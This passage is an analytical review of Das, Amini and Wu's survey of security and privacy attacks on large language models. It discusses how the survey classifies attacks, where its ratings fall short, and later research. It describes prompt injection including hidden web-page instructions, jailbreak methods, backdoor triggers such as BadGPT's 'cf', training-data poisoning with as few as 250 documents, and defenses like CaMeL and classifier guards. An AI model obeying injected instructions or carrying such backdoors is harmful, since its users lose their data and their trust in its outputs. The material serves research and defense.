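# "Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models: A Survey" by Das, Amini and Wu

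## What is the survey, and how was it put together?

*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), by Das, Amini and Wu, surveys known attacks on large language models and the defenses that researchers have proposed against them. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and that developers then adjust to follow instructions. The survey contains no new experiments. It sorts attacks published by others into seven classes, four of security and three of privacy, matches each class with defenses, and lists the problems the authors consider unsolved. People read surveys to learn what is known in a field and what is missing, so it matters how the authors chose and graded their material.

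### How the models work, and what an attacker can see

Developers first pre-train a model on public internet text, books and other writing. Software splits the text into tokens, and the network passes them through many layers in which an attention mechanism weighs how much each token bears on the others. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches a stopping point. Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training for a particular task or subject. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

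Users steer the trained model with prompts, the instructions and questions they type in. A prompt can also include a few worked examples, from which the model picks up a new task. Das and colleagues describe this "few-shot" learning somewhat loosely as training on a small number of examples. With LLMs, the examples usually sit in the prompt, and the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) don't change. This matters for security because tampering with training data can alter the parameters for every later user, while tampering with a prompt affects one conversation.

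How much damage an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its parameters or its gradients, the quantities used in training to adjust each parameter. According to Das and colleagues, an attacker limited to outputs may recover a small amount of private training data with well-chosen questions, and one who also has gradients can reconstruct far more of it, accurately. They acknowledge that white-box access is often unrealistic because companies do not release the internals of their commercial models. The line between the two kinds of access is also not always clear. The survey lists as black-box an attack called TAB, which tests whether a model will reveal users' text from its training set, but TAB needs the model's top-ranked candidates for each next token, which a company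 can withhold while still selling access to the model.

The first version of the survey cites a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, and a web explainer by the internet company Cloudflare for the general meaning of security and privacy. It then defines attacks by the attacker's goal. A security attack aims to make the model malfunction, for instance by giving harmful or inappropriate answers to harmless questions. A privacy attack aims to extract personal details, private training data or other sensitive information from the model. The survey also lists producing harmful content as a goal of privacy attacks, so the two definitions overlap.

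### Authors and versions

Badhan Chandra Das, M. Hadi Amini and Yanzhao Wu all work at the Knight Foundation School of Computing and Information Sciences at Florida International University in Miami. The US Department of Homeland Security funded part of the work. Amini had already co-written a survey on federated learning, in which many participants train one model by sharing parameter updates but not their data. That background may help explain why gradient leakage, the reconstruction of private text from such updates, is a separate class in this survey.

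Das, Amini and Wu posted version 1 on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 30 January 2024, and version 2 on 14 November 2024. The final article, *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2025), is article 152 in volume 57, issue 6, of *ACM Computing Surveys* and runs to 39 pages. The university's record dates it 1 June 2025, but other researchers cite it as February 2025, probably because it appeared online before its issue did. Its published abstract differs from version 2's in only a few words. "The survey" below means version 2 unless the text names another version.

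Version 2 of the survey appeared on arXiv ten months after version 1, with a great deal of new material. The reference list grew from 221 entries to more than 330. The table comparing the survey with earlier works grew from 17 works to 22, and it now grades them with stars instead of using ticks. Version 2 also adds attacks on agents, which are programs in which an LLM takes actions with tools, and on retrieval systems, which look up documents and pass them to a model. One added attack, AgentPoison, plants harmful entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base. For privacy attacks, version 2 has tables that list each attack and rate its impact, where version 1 had a figure of examples.

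The discussion of explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a model gave a particular output, is also new. These methods can help defenders find the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or pattern. But attackers can also use explanations to learn about the inside of a model. In work on image models, private training data could be reconstructed more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of neural network, and Das and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited work on the question for LLMs.

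The revision added more than it removed. Version 2 still says it is unclear whether models other than ChatGPT, such as the open chatbot Vicuna, are vulnerable, although it reports attacks on Vicuna elsewhere. Version 1 had the same contradiction. It said that SmoothLLM, a defense that scrambles several copies of a prompt and pools the model's answers, cut attack success on Vicuna fifty-fold, which implies that some attacks had worked. The November 2024 text also still refers to "the new Bing AI chatbot", which Microsoft had launched in February 2023. Access dates in the reference list reflect the two periods of writing, with older web pages marked 28 January 2024 and newer ones October 2024. Anyone who quotes the survey on what was unknown in late 2024 should therefore check whether the sentence was already in version 1.

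### Grading the competition

The starred table has 11 graded columns, including one for each of the seven attack classes, one for whether a work pairs attacks with defenses, and one for its analysis of future research. A cross means no discussion, and one to three stars mean slight, moderate or extensive discussion. Das, Amini and Wu gave their own survey three stars in all 11 columns and rated each of the 22 other works much lower overall.

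Surveys commonly include such a table to justify adding another survey, and readers expect it to favor the new one. But this comparison is lopsided in ways that a reader can check. Seven of the 22 works are purely experimental papers about a single attack or defense. One of them introduced TAG, a method for reconstructing training text from gradients. It gets three stars for gradient leakage and crosses in the other ten columns, which only shows that it is not a survey. Another column is headed "AR", which the caption doesn't explain. It probably stands for application-based risks, the subject of one of the survey's chapters. All 22 works have a cross there, even though the table lists the main topic of one of them, a paper by Xiaodong Wu and colleagues, as "application-based privacy threats".

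The more informative rows are those for rival surveys. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024), which first appeared in June 2024, covers much of the same ground. Das and colleagues gave it three stars for backdoors, for data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and for matching attacks with defenses, but a cross for leaks of personal information. They gave a review by Yao and colleagues only one star for each of four attack classes. By contrast, *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) compared four surveys, including the one by Das and colleagues, and called Yao's the most comprehensive, with 281 papers analyzed. Both judgments could be right, because a review can cover many papers and say little about each. The table can't settle this, because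 Das and colleagues never state how much discussion earns a second or third star.

### Impact ratings and the missing search protocol

The attack tables have a similar weakness, with larger consequences. They cover 37 attacks, 26 on security and 11 on privacy, and list an "impact" for each, from low to very high. Das, Amini and Wu do not explain these ratings. Impact might mean how often an attack succeeds, how much harm a successful attack does, how many deployed systems it threatens, or how few resources it takes to carry out, and an attack could rank high on one of these and low on another.

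AutoPrompt is an example of the difficulty. Taylor Shin and colleagues published it in 2020 as an automatic search for prompts that bring out what a model has already learned. They tested it on masked language models, an earlier and much smaller kind that fills in blanks in a sentence. Version 1 of the survey describes good scores on judging sentiment and recalling facts. Das and colleagues rate the impact as very high, although none of this is an attack on an LLM. The rating is defensible if they meant influence on later research, because later automated jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse) borrowed the search technique. Those results don't support the rating as a measure of danger to models in use.

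Das, Amini and Wu call for future research into better ways to measure the impact of attacks on LLMs. They also complain that most attacks had been tried only on small models. Both points are sensible, and both give reason to doubt their 37 ratings, which are best read as three researchers' impressions. An organization deciding which risk to deal with first would need the success rates and test conditions from the original papers.

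The survey's main text also does not explain how Das, Amini and Wu found those papers. It lists no databases, search terms or search dates, and gives no rule for including or excluding papers. De Maio and colleagues, by contrast, do report such a protocol. They list their databases and nine search strings for finding earlier surveys, each combining "large language models" or "LLM" with a word such as "attacks" or "robustness", plus two templates for finding papers on a particular vulnerability. They then followed up references by hand. They included only papers from 2021 to 2025 that deal explicitly with LLMs or related models, excluded technical and policy reports, and generally required peer review, which left 66 papers.

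A stated protocol does not guarantee a better survey. De Maio and colleagues used some discretion in applying theirs, making exceptions for a few papers without peer review because of their relevance or citations. A strict peer-review requirement would have suited Das and colleagues poorly in January 2024, because much of the research on attacking chatbots existed only as preprints (papers posted before peer review). A broad, informal search was a reasonable way to cover such a fast-moving field.

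Readers can't check the survey's negative claims, because nobody can repeat the search behind them. A reader can check the description of a particular attack by looking up the cited paper, but when Das and colleagues write that few defenses exist for some class of attack, or that they have found none designed for LLMs, the claim is only as reliable as their search. Many of the research gaps the survey identifies are claims of this kind. They may well be correct, but each needs independent support before anyone relies on it.

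### Reception

Florida International University's record for the article by Das and colleagues labels it an "ESI Most Cited Paper". ESI stands for Essential Science Indicators, a Clarivate database that identifies papers with unusually many citations for their field and year. The record doesn't include a citation count or a date for the label. *ACM Computing Surveys* also accepted the competing survey by Wang for publication in 2025, so there was evidently enough demand for overviews of the subject for one journal to take two.

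That many citations show that other researchers find the survey convenient to cite, often in an introductory sentence about the risks of LLMs, but not that they checked its ratings or agreed with its list of gaps. For example, De Maio and colleagues gave it more than a passing citation in October 2025, counting it among "four major surveys" and praising the way it matches each threat with defenses. Yet their running text attributed it to "Zhang et al.", although their reference list has the right names.

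Their main criticism was that the survey deals mostly with inference, the stage at which a finished model answers prompts, and gives limited coverage to training and deployment. The claim about training is hard to accept, because three of the seven classes (backdoors, data poisoning and gradient leakage) involve interfering with training or observing it. Their criticism is stronger on deployment, because none of the seven classes is devoted to attacks that knock a service offline or to flaws in the software around a model.

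## How does the survey classify attacks, and does the classification hold up?

Das and colleagues say that earlier authors grouped attacks either by the attacker's goal or by method, and that they chose to group them by goal. The top level of their scheme does this, separating security attacks from privacy attacks. But most of the seven classes underneath are named after methods, and this mismatch causes many of the scheme's problems.

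### The seven classes

The survey's security half divides attacks into two groups. The first, "prompt hacking", covers attacks through a trained model's input and has two classes, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Prompt injection makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its assigned ones. Some injections make an application produce a phrase the attacker chose (goal hijacking), and others make it reveal its developers' hidden prompt (prompt leaking). One example of prompt injection is HOUYI, which targets applications built on an LLM and is modeled on older attacks that insert commands into websites. Jailbreaks get around a model's safety training. PAIR automates the search for jailbreak prompts and often succeeds in fewer than twenty queries.

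The second group, "adversarial attacks", contains backdoors and data poisoning. A backdoor stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, as in the BadGPT attack. Data poisoning targets the data used for training or fine-tuning, or the documents that a model retrieves. In Schuster and colleagues' attack on code-completion tools, for example, the attacker puts crafted files in open-source repositories, and developers collect them as training data.

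The privacy half has three classes:

- Gradient leakage recovers private training text from parameter updates. LAMP does this with the help of a second language model, which steers the guesses toward natural-sounding text.
- Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. SaMIA samples several texts from the model and measures how far they overlap with the text in question.
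- PII leakage is a model's disclosure of personally identifiable information (PII), such as a phone number, from its training data. ProPILE tests how readily a model gives out one such detail when the prompt contains others about the same person.

### The "CF" example

Das and colleagues break an attack into the attacker, the "attack entity" and the goal. In their example of a backdoor attack, the attacker is a malicious developer, the attack entity is the training data or the model itself, and the goal is to make the model malfunction. The developer uses poisoned samples to train the model to react to the word "CF". Adding "CF" to a harmless question then makes the model bypass its safety training and produce inappropriate content, which in the illustration is just random text.

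The caption and the main text differ on who adds the trigger, and so describe different threats. In the caption, a malicious user types it. In the main text, the malicious developer slips it into an innocent user's question. A malicious user who types the trigger gets the bad answer himself, so the harm depends on what he does with it. If the developer adds the trigger, an innocent user gets the bad answer, but the developer has to control the path between user and model, and anyone who controls that path could simply change the answer.

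The trigger word "cf" comes from *BadGPT*, a short paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training uses a reward model, a second network that learns from people's judgments to score answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tampered with a tenth of the preference data so that the reward model gave high scores to wrong answers when "cf" was present. They then used it to fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on movie reviews. Adding "cf" to a question about a scathing review changed the model's answer from negative to positive. The trigger worked 98.37% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 93.76% to 92.64%, so a user running normal tests would have noticed little.

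Shi and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass from a reward model into a language model. Das and colleagues added harmful content and getting past safety training for their illustration; neither was part of the experiment. The survey's attack table also describes the victims as ChatGPT users who download a malicious model. In the original scenario, they are people who can't get ChatGPT's parameters and download a supposed equivalent from a stranger.

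"Attack entity" is the weakest of the three components. In the backdoor example, it means what the attacker corrupts. In the survey's example of a privacy attack, it covers what the attacker wants (the private training data), the tool (the malicious prompt) and the level of access (black-box access to the model). Security researchers normally keep these separate, because a defender can often take away the access without being able to remove the data.

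### Where the classes overlap

That companion example is a jailbreak, and the survey calls jailbreaking "a privacy attack category". Yet its outline puts jailbreaks under security, and the security chapter discusses them at length. The confusion is understandable, because an attacker may use a jailbreak to get forbidden instructions or somebody's phone number. In the example, a user tricks a model into giving out email addresses and contact numbers, and the security table includes a jailbreak that does the same, multi-step jailbreaking. A scheme that really sorted attacks by goal would have to split jailbreaks between security and privacy.

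It would have to split other classes too. Prompt leaking exposes confidential text but counts as a security attack, as does a backdoor by He and colleagues that makes a fine-tuned model reveal addresses and patient IDs. Das and colleagues acknowledge that different classes can share a goal, and they draw arrows between them in an overview figure, so the goal doesn't determine the class.

The survey's definition of "adversarial attacks" does not fully fit the data poisoning and backdoor attacks it places in that group. Das and colleagues use a standard formula from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. If *f* is the model, *x* an input and *y* the correct answer, the attacker looks for a small change *η* such that *f*(*x* + *η*) ≠ *y*. The model's parameters stay fixed. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker changes the training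 set and therefore the parameters, and the model may then fail on unaltered inputs. A backdoor usually needs both altered parameters and a trigger in the input.

The surrounding text switches between these cases, placing the change first in the training data, then in inputs at the testing phase, and then in the training data again. The accompanying diagram instead shows a malicious user telling the model to ignore its previous prompt and give a set response. This is prompt injection, which the survey puts in the other group. Attacks that do fit the formula have no class of their own. The survey ends its discussion of data poisoning with experiments in which typing errors and distracting sentences misled ChatGPT, although these experiments involved no poisoned data.

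The two classes in this group, backdoor attacks and data poisoning, also overlap. BadGPT is a backdoor planted by poisoning, and the survey's comparison table gives it three stars for backdoors and one for data poisoning. TrojanLM is listed as data poisoning, but it activates malicious functions when a trigger appears, which matches the survey's description of a backdoor. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, the rival survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), calls a backdoor attack a variant of poisoning. That is more accurate, although the same survey also describes backdoors that an attacker plants by editing the model directly, without poisoned data.

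Two of the attacks the survey lists do not involve training. BadChain, in the backdoor class, inserts a corrupt step into the model's reasoning and needs no access to training data or parameters. AgentPoison, in the data poisoning class, affects only what an agent looks up. Das and colleagues define data poisoning as manipulation of training data, which excludes AgentPoison. Widening the definition to include retrieved data would fix this.

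### Three misplaced papers

Some entries look odd only when read beside the original papers. The clearest mistake concerns *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a method called GBDA. GBDA starts with a text the attacker already has and looks for a version that reads much the same but makes a classifier err. Das and colleagues present it as one of the earliest gradient leakage attacks on language models and list as a limitation that it can recover only tokens, though it doesn't recover anything.

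This search is difficult in text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a small amount. Guo and colleagues therefore give every possible token a probability at each position and adjust these probabilities smoothly. They minimize a quantity with three parts: one that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, a penalty for unnatural language and a penalty for changing the meaning. They then sample the adversarial text from the final probabilities. On a set of news articles, the method cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%.

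The word "gradient" probably caused the mix-up. GBDA uses gradients to decide how to change an input, whereas a leakage attack takes gradients that someone else computed from private text and reconstructs the text from them. Das and colleagues suggest defending against GBDA by training a model so that small perturbations have little effect, which suits the attack that Guo's team actually built. GBDA is also one of the few methods in the survey that fit its formula for adversarial attacks. Without GBDA, the gradient leakage section of the attack table has only two entries, TAG and LAMP. The reference list contains the GBDA paper twice, once with the authors' names scrambled.

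The survey's classification of AutoPrompt, a prompt-search method, as a prompt injection is doubtful, and its "very high" impact rating is hard to defend. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) state in *AutoPrompt* that their goal is to analyze models. They add a few tokens to a fill-in-the-blank question, using gradients to choose the tokens that best elicit facts the model has learned. With these prompts, BERT's top answer was correct 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. This setting has no developer instructions to override, and the person running the search has full access to the model.

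AutoPrompt is linked to attacks through an older paper. Shin and colleagues adapted its search method from 2019 work by Wallace and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues describe as finding short snippets that make a model misclassify any input they accompany. The 2019 work would have been a better entry. Wang and colleagues more fittingly cite AutoPrompt as an example of prompt engineering, the ordinary practice of writing effective prompts.

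*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is correctly classed as poisoning, but it attacks image generators rather than language models. It poisons them so that a request for one thing produces a picture of another. As few as 50 specially made images were likely to make one version of Stable Diffusion, a popular generator, draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. This works because even a huge training set contains relatively little about most subjects. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the concepts counted were each linked to less than 0.04% of the images, and an attacker has to outweigh only the images linked to the targeted concept. Nightshade needs no trigger, so it is a clear example of poisoning without a backdoor.

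Das and colleagues mention that Nightshade works on image generators, but then name it among methods tested on language models or small LLMs. Nightshade's poisoned training images look normal to a person, while the poisoned generator's output is visibly wrong, but Das and colleagues write that the generated images look identical to real ones. Notably for a classification by goal, they also leave out the purpose that Shan and colleagues propose for the tool, which is to let artists and publishers deter companies from training on their work without permission.

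### Other ways to sort the same attacks

An example helps compare this scheme with its alternatives. An LLM agent is reading a web page for its user, and the page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything into the model. Whoever wrote the page is the attacker, the agent sends the files, and the user is the victim.

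Wang and colleagues sort attacks by five scenarios in a model's life: pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval, deployment and use in agents. For each scenario, they name the people or systems that might be malicious. De Maio and colleagues sort attacks into training, inference and deployment phases. Their deployment phase covers only weaknesses that arise between a model and the software around it.

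NIST published a revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. The survey included an earlier edition among the 22 works in its comparison table and gave it a single star or a cross in every column. The revision classifies an attacker's objectives and means separately. For generative AI, the objectives are to disrupt a system's availability, damage its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. The means include supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. This removes the survey's difficulty with jailbreaks, since direct prompting can serve more than one objective.

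OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, takes a more practical approach. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 lists risks for people who build products, and OWASP does not try to keep the entries from overlapping. It published a separate list for agents in December 2025.

| Scheme | Place of the instruction hidden in a web page |
|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Prompt injection, under security |
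| Wang and colleagues | No exact place; the nearest is poisoning of a retrieval system by a malicious contributor |
| De Maio and colleagues | Inference or deployment, depending on whether the model or its tools count as the weak point |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, with privacy as the objective |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt injection, with "excessive agency" for the agent's power to send files |
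| OWASP, agents | Agent goal hijack |

Das and colleagues discuss this case, warning that models may process web material in which an attacker has planted instructions and that this is hard to prevent. Their label is right, but listing the case under security obscures the victim's loss of private files, and their illustrations allow only for malicious developers and users. Wang and colleagues handle the case less well. They give agents a separate scenario, but the attackers they consider in it are malicious users and malicious agents, which leaves out the author of a web page. NIST's scheme handles the case best because it records both how the attack enters and what it is for.

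A life-cycle scheme has the advantage of showing each team what to worry about at its own stage of the work. But authors who use the stage names differently can reach conflicting verdicts. Wang and colleagues credit the survey with covering fine-tuning and deployment, but not pre-training, retrieval or agents. De Maio and colleagues found it thin on deployment, but the two teams disagree mainly over the meaning of "deployment", which Wang's team uses to include ordinary attacks through prompts.

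The attack tables contradict another criticism from De Maio's team, that the survey is thin on training. Of the 37 attacks listed, 14 are in the backdoor and data poisoning classes and three more are under gradient leakage. Excluding BadChain, AgentPoison and GBDA leaves 14 that involve training, more than a third of the total. The papers that De Maio's team selected for its own review are weighted more heavily toward inference, with 39 on that phase, 18 on training and 10 on deployment.

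### What the seven classes leave out

The survey has no class for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities or discovers its settings by querying it. Das and colleagues mention it only near the end, when discussing whether explanations of a model's behavior help attackers. Wang and colleagues treat it as a privacy attack on the model's owner, and describe a case in which researchers trained a medium-sized model on a larger one's answers. The omission is hard to understand, because model extraction can work through an ordinary paid account, while gradient leakage, which has its own class, requires access that outsiders rarely have.

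Denial of service is also missing, although the definition of security that Das and colleagues quote includes preventing it. De Maio and colleagues include it among the eight neglected threats they study in depth. OWASP's 2025 list covers it under "unbounded consumption", along with copying models through repeated queries.

The survey has no single class for supply-chain attacks, which reach a developer through a component from someone else. Several of the backdoors it describes depend on a victim downloading a poisoned dataset or model, but a company deciding whether to trust a downloaded model would have to collect the relevant passages itself. The survey covers agents with tools a little better, describing backdoored agents and injections that make a chatbot run unwanted database commands. It has little on the risks that arise when agents work together. Wang and colleagues, by contrast,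 describe agents passing private data to others that should not have it, and one malicious agent influencing the rest.

The chapter on applications mostly discusses errors that occur without any attacker, so it does little to show how the seven classes apply in particular industries, which might have filled some of these gaps. In transport, the main worries are bias in the analysis of accident reports and poor performance on self-driving tasks, though Das and colleagues also mention leaks of personal data. For education they discuss misconceptions and overreliance, and for science they cite Galactica, a Meta model for scientific text that the company withdrew soon after launch because it produced falsehoods.

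The passage on government describes an attacker who used GPT-3.5 to write biographies of British members of parliament for phishing emails. This attacker used the model as a tool against the politicians, whereas the seven classes cover attacks on the model or its data. The healthcare passage is mainly about wrong treatment advice, inconsistent answers and the sensitivity of medical records. It does not mention the backdoor that extracts patient IDs, which the survey describes fifteen pages earlier.

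## Which security gaps did it name, and have they been closed?

Most of the security gaps that Das and colleagues name concern limited testing. Researchers had tried most attacks and defenses only on small language models, and often only on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. BadAgent, a backdoor attack on agents, was tested on models with 6 and 13 billion parameters, but not on one as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Many of the defenses came from image recognition or older language models and had not been tested on GPT-4 or Llama 3. Das and colleagues blame the limited testing on the price of access to commercial models. They also complain that the field has few measures of whether an attack or a defense works.

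This was a fair description in 2024, but part of it is out of date. Jailbreak researchers now test leading commercial models, though controlled experiments on poisoned training data still use much smaller ones.

### Jailbreaks

The survey singles out SmoothLLM as an effective defense. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and gives all the copies to the model. It then follows the majority of the answers, so if most are refusals, the user gets a refusal.

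SmoothLLM, which scrambles copies of a request and takes a majority vote, suits attacks such as GCG, an automated search for a string of odd-looking text that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Changing a few characters usually breaks the string. If an attack survives the scrambling in 20% of copies, and the copies behave independently, it succeeds in a majority of ten copies less than 1% of the time. But a role-playing story in ordinary English might survive in 80% of copies, and it would then succeed in a majority about 97% of the time, so the vote would help the attacker. Das and colleagues nonetheless recommend SmoothLLM against DAN, a well-known set of handwritten role-play prompts. They report a hundredfold cut in attack success on Llama 2 without saying which attacks it applies to. Their main text also credits SmoothLLM to Zou and colleagues, who wrote GCG,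 although the survey's comparison table correctly credits Robey and colleagues.

Another defense in the survey, the self-reminder, adds an instruction reminding ChatGPT how to behave. It cut the success rate of role-playing jailbreaks from 67.21% to 19.34%. That was a large improvement for such a simple measure, but almost one in five attempts still worked, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

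On attacks, Das and colleagues write that manual prompts are often more effective than automated ones, but their own figures suggest the opposite. MASTERKEY, which fine-tunes a language model to write jailbreaks, succeeded 21.58% of the time on average, against 7.33% for existing prompts. They also support part of the argument with AutoPrompt, whose automatic prompts beat handwritten ones. A person working on one specific request may still do better than a general-purpose tool, which seems to be what they meant.

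Later defenses use separate models to check the chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. A model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests wrote example questions and answers for each category, and the team varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token as the chatbot writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

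Anthropic tested two versions of the system. The first, a strict prototype, refused far more than later versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000, and they spent more than 3,000 hours on it by the team's estimate. None of them got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The second version was practical to deploy, but the evidence for it comes from automated tests. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computation.

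A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another. The variation worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's abilities less.

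Their new system reads each answer together with its question. To save money, it first applies a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations, which takes almost no extra computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. It adds 3.5% as much computation as the older design did.

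Cunningham and colleagues found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of attacks. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight of their test questions. The older design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The improvement in robustness is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

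The reduction in false refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But when they compared the designs directly, the older one refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The clearest advance is the reduction in computation.

The two Anthropic papers also show the problem with measures that the survey described. In 2025, the team tested whether an attack could get the model to answer all ten questions. In 2026, the team defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions. Both teams counted an answer as harmful if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, but the resulting rates are not directly comparable.

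Outside testers have had more success than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts found universal jailbreaks in one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request, but AISI's testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This settles the survey's doubt about whether chatbots other than ChatGPT were vulnerable, and it makes the preference for handwritten attacks look dated.

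### Prompt injection

Two of the survey's defenses against prompt injection try to detect attacks. The first, perplexity filtering, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a set threshold. It works well on machine-generated gibberish, but an instruction in fluent English has low perplexity and gets through.

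The second defense checks whether the response is one the application should give. An application that sorts email should answer only "spam" or "non-spam", so any other answer suggests that somebody has hijacked it. Das and colleagues point out that this fails when the injected task resembles the real one. If a spammer plants an instruction to label the message "non-spam", the answer is valid and the check misses the attack. It would also miss JudgeDeceiver, an attack on models that grade other models' work, because the corrupted verdict still has the expected form.

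The survey's more promising ideas for protecting chatbots that query databases are to restrict the chatbot's database permissions, or to rewrite each query so that it reaches only what the user may see. Neither depends on the model detecting the attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this principle to agents in general. The reason for this approach, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), is that defenses based on prompts or fine-tuning offer no guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

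CaMeL divides the work between two models. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A "quarantined" model processes untrusted material such as web pages, but can't use any tools. A separate program runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. If a web page contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the model that writes the plan never receives that instruction. If the stranger's address still ends up in an email command, the program can trace it to an untrusted source and block the email.

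*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injection attacks, with "comparable task performance". A plan made in advance works well for a request to summarize a document and email the summary to a colleague, but much less well for a request to do whatever an email asks, because the necessary steps are in the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a strict policy will block some legitimate actions.

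*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a further weakness in the restricted version of Python that CaMeL uses for its plans. Features inherited from Python, such as its error handling, make a plan hard to analyze before it runs, and they prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security. Even a simpler language would not help with the spam example, because CaMeL is much better at limiting what a deceived model can do than at preventing the deception. False statements in the text can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong label, without any forbidden transfer of data.

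### Poisoned training data

Das and colleagues left open whether poisoning attacks would work on large models. It was reasonable to think they wouldn't, because developers train larger models on more text, and if an attacker must control a fixed share of that text, they have to plant more documents as models grow. Earlier experiments had assumed a share of 0.1%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative, that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each had an ordinary opening, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the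 trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The main experiments used about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have to plant about 7,100 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, but in the experiment 250 were enough for both.

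This also makes filtering look less useful. The survey describes a perplexity-based search that found fewer than half of the poisoned examples in a sentiment analysis test. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to remain after filtering, and the filter removes half, the attacker only has to plant 500.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Because these backdoors affect open-ended writing, the work also addresses the survey's criticism that backdoor research rarely went beyond classification.

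The question about size is only partly answered. Das and colleagues call models of 6 and 13 billion parameters small, and Souly's largest model has 13 billion. The trend across a twentyfold range of model sizes is good evidence, but the claim that 250 documents would compromise a leading commercial model is an extrapolation. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complicated ones might need more examples. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. In a separate experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

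### Finding a backdoor afterwards

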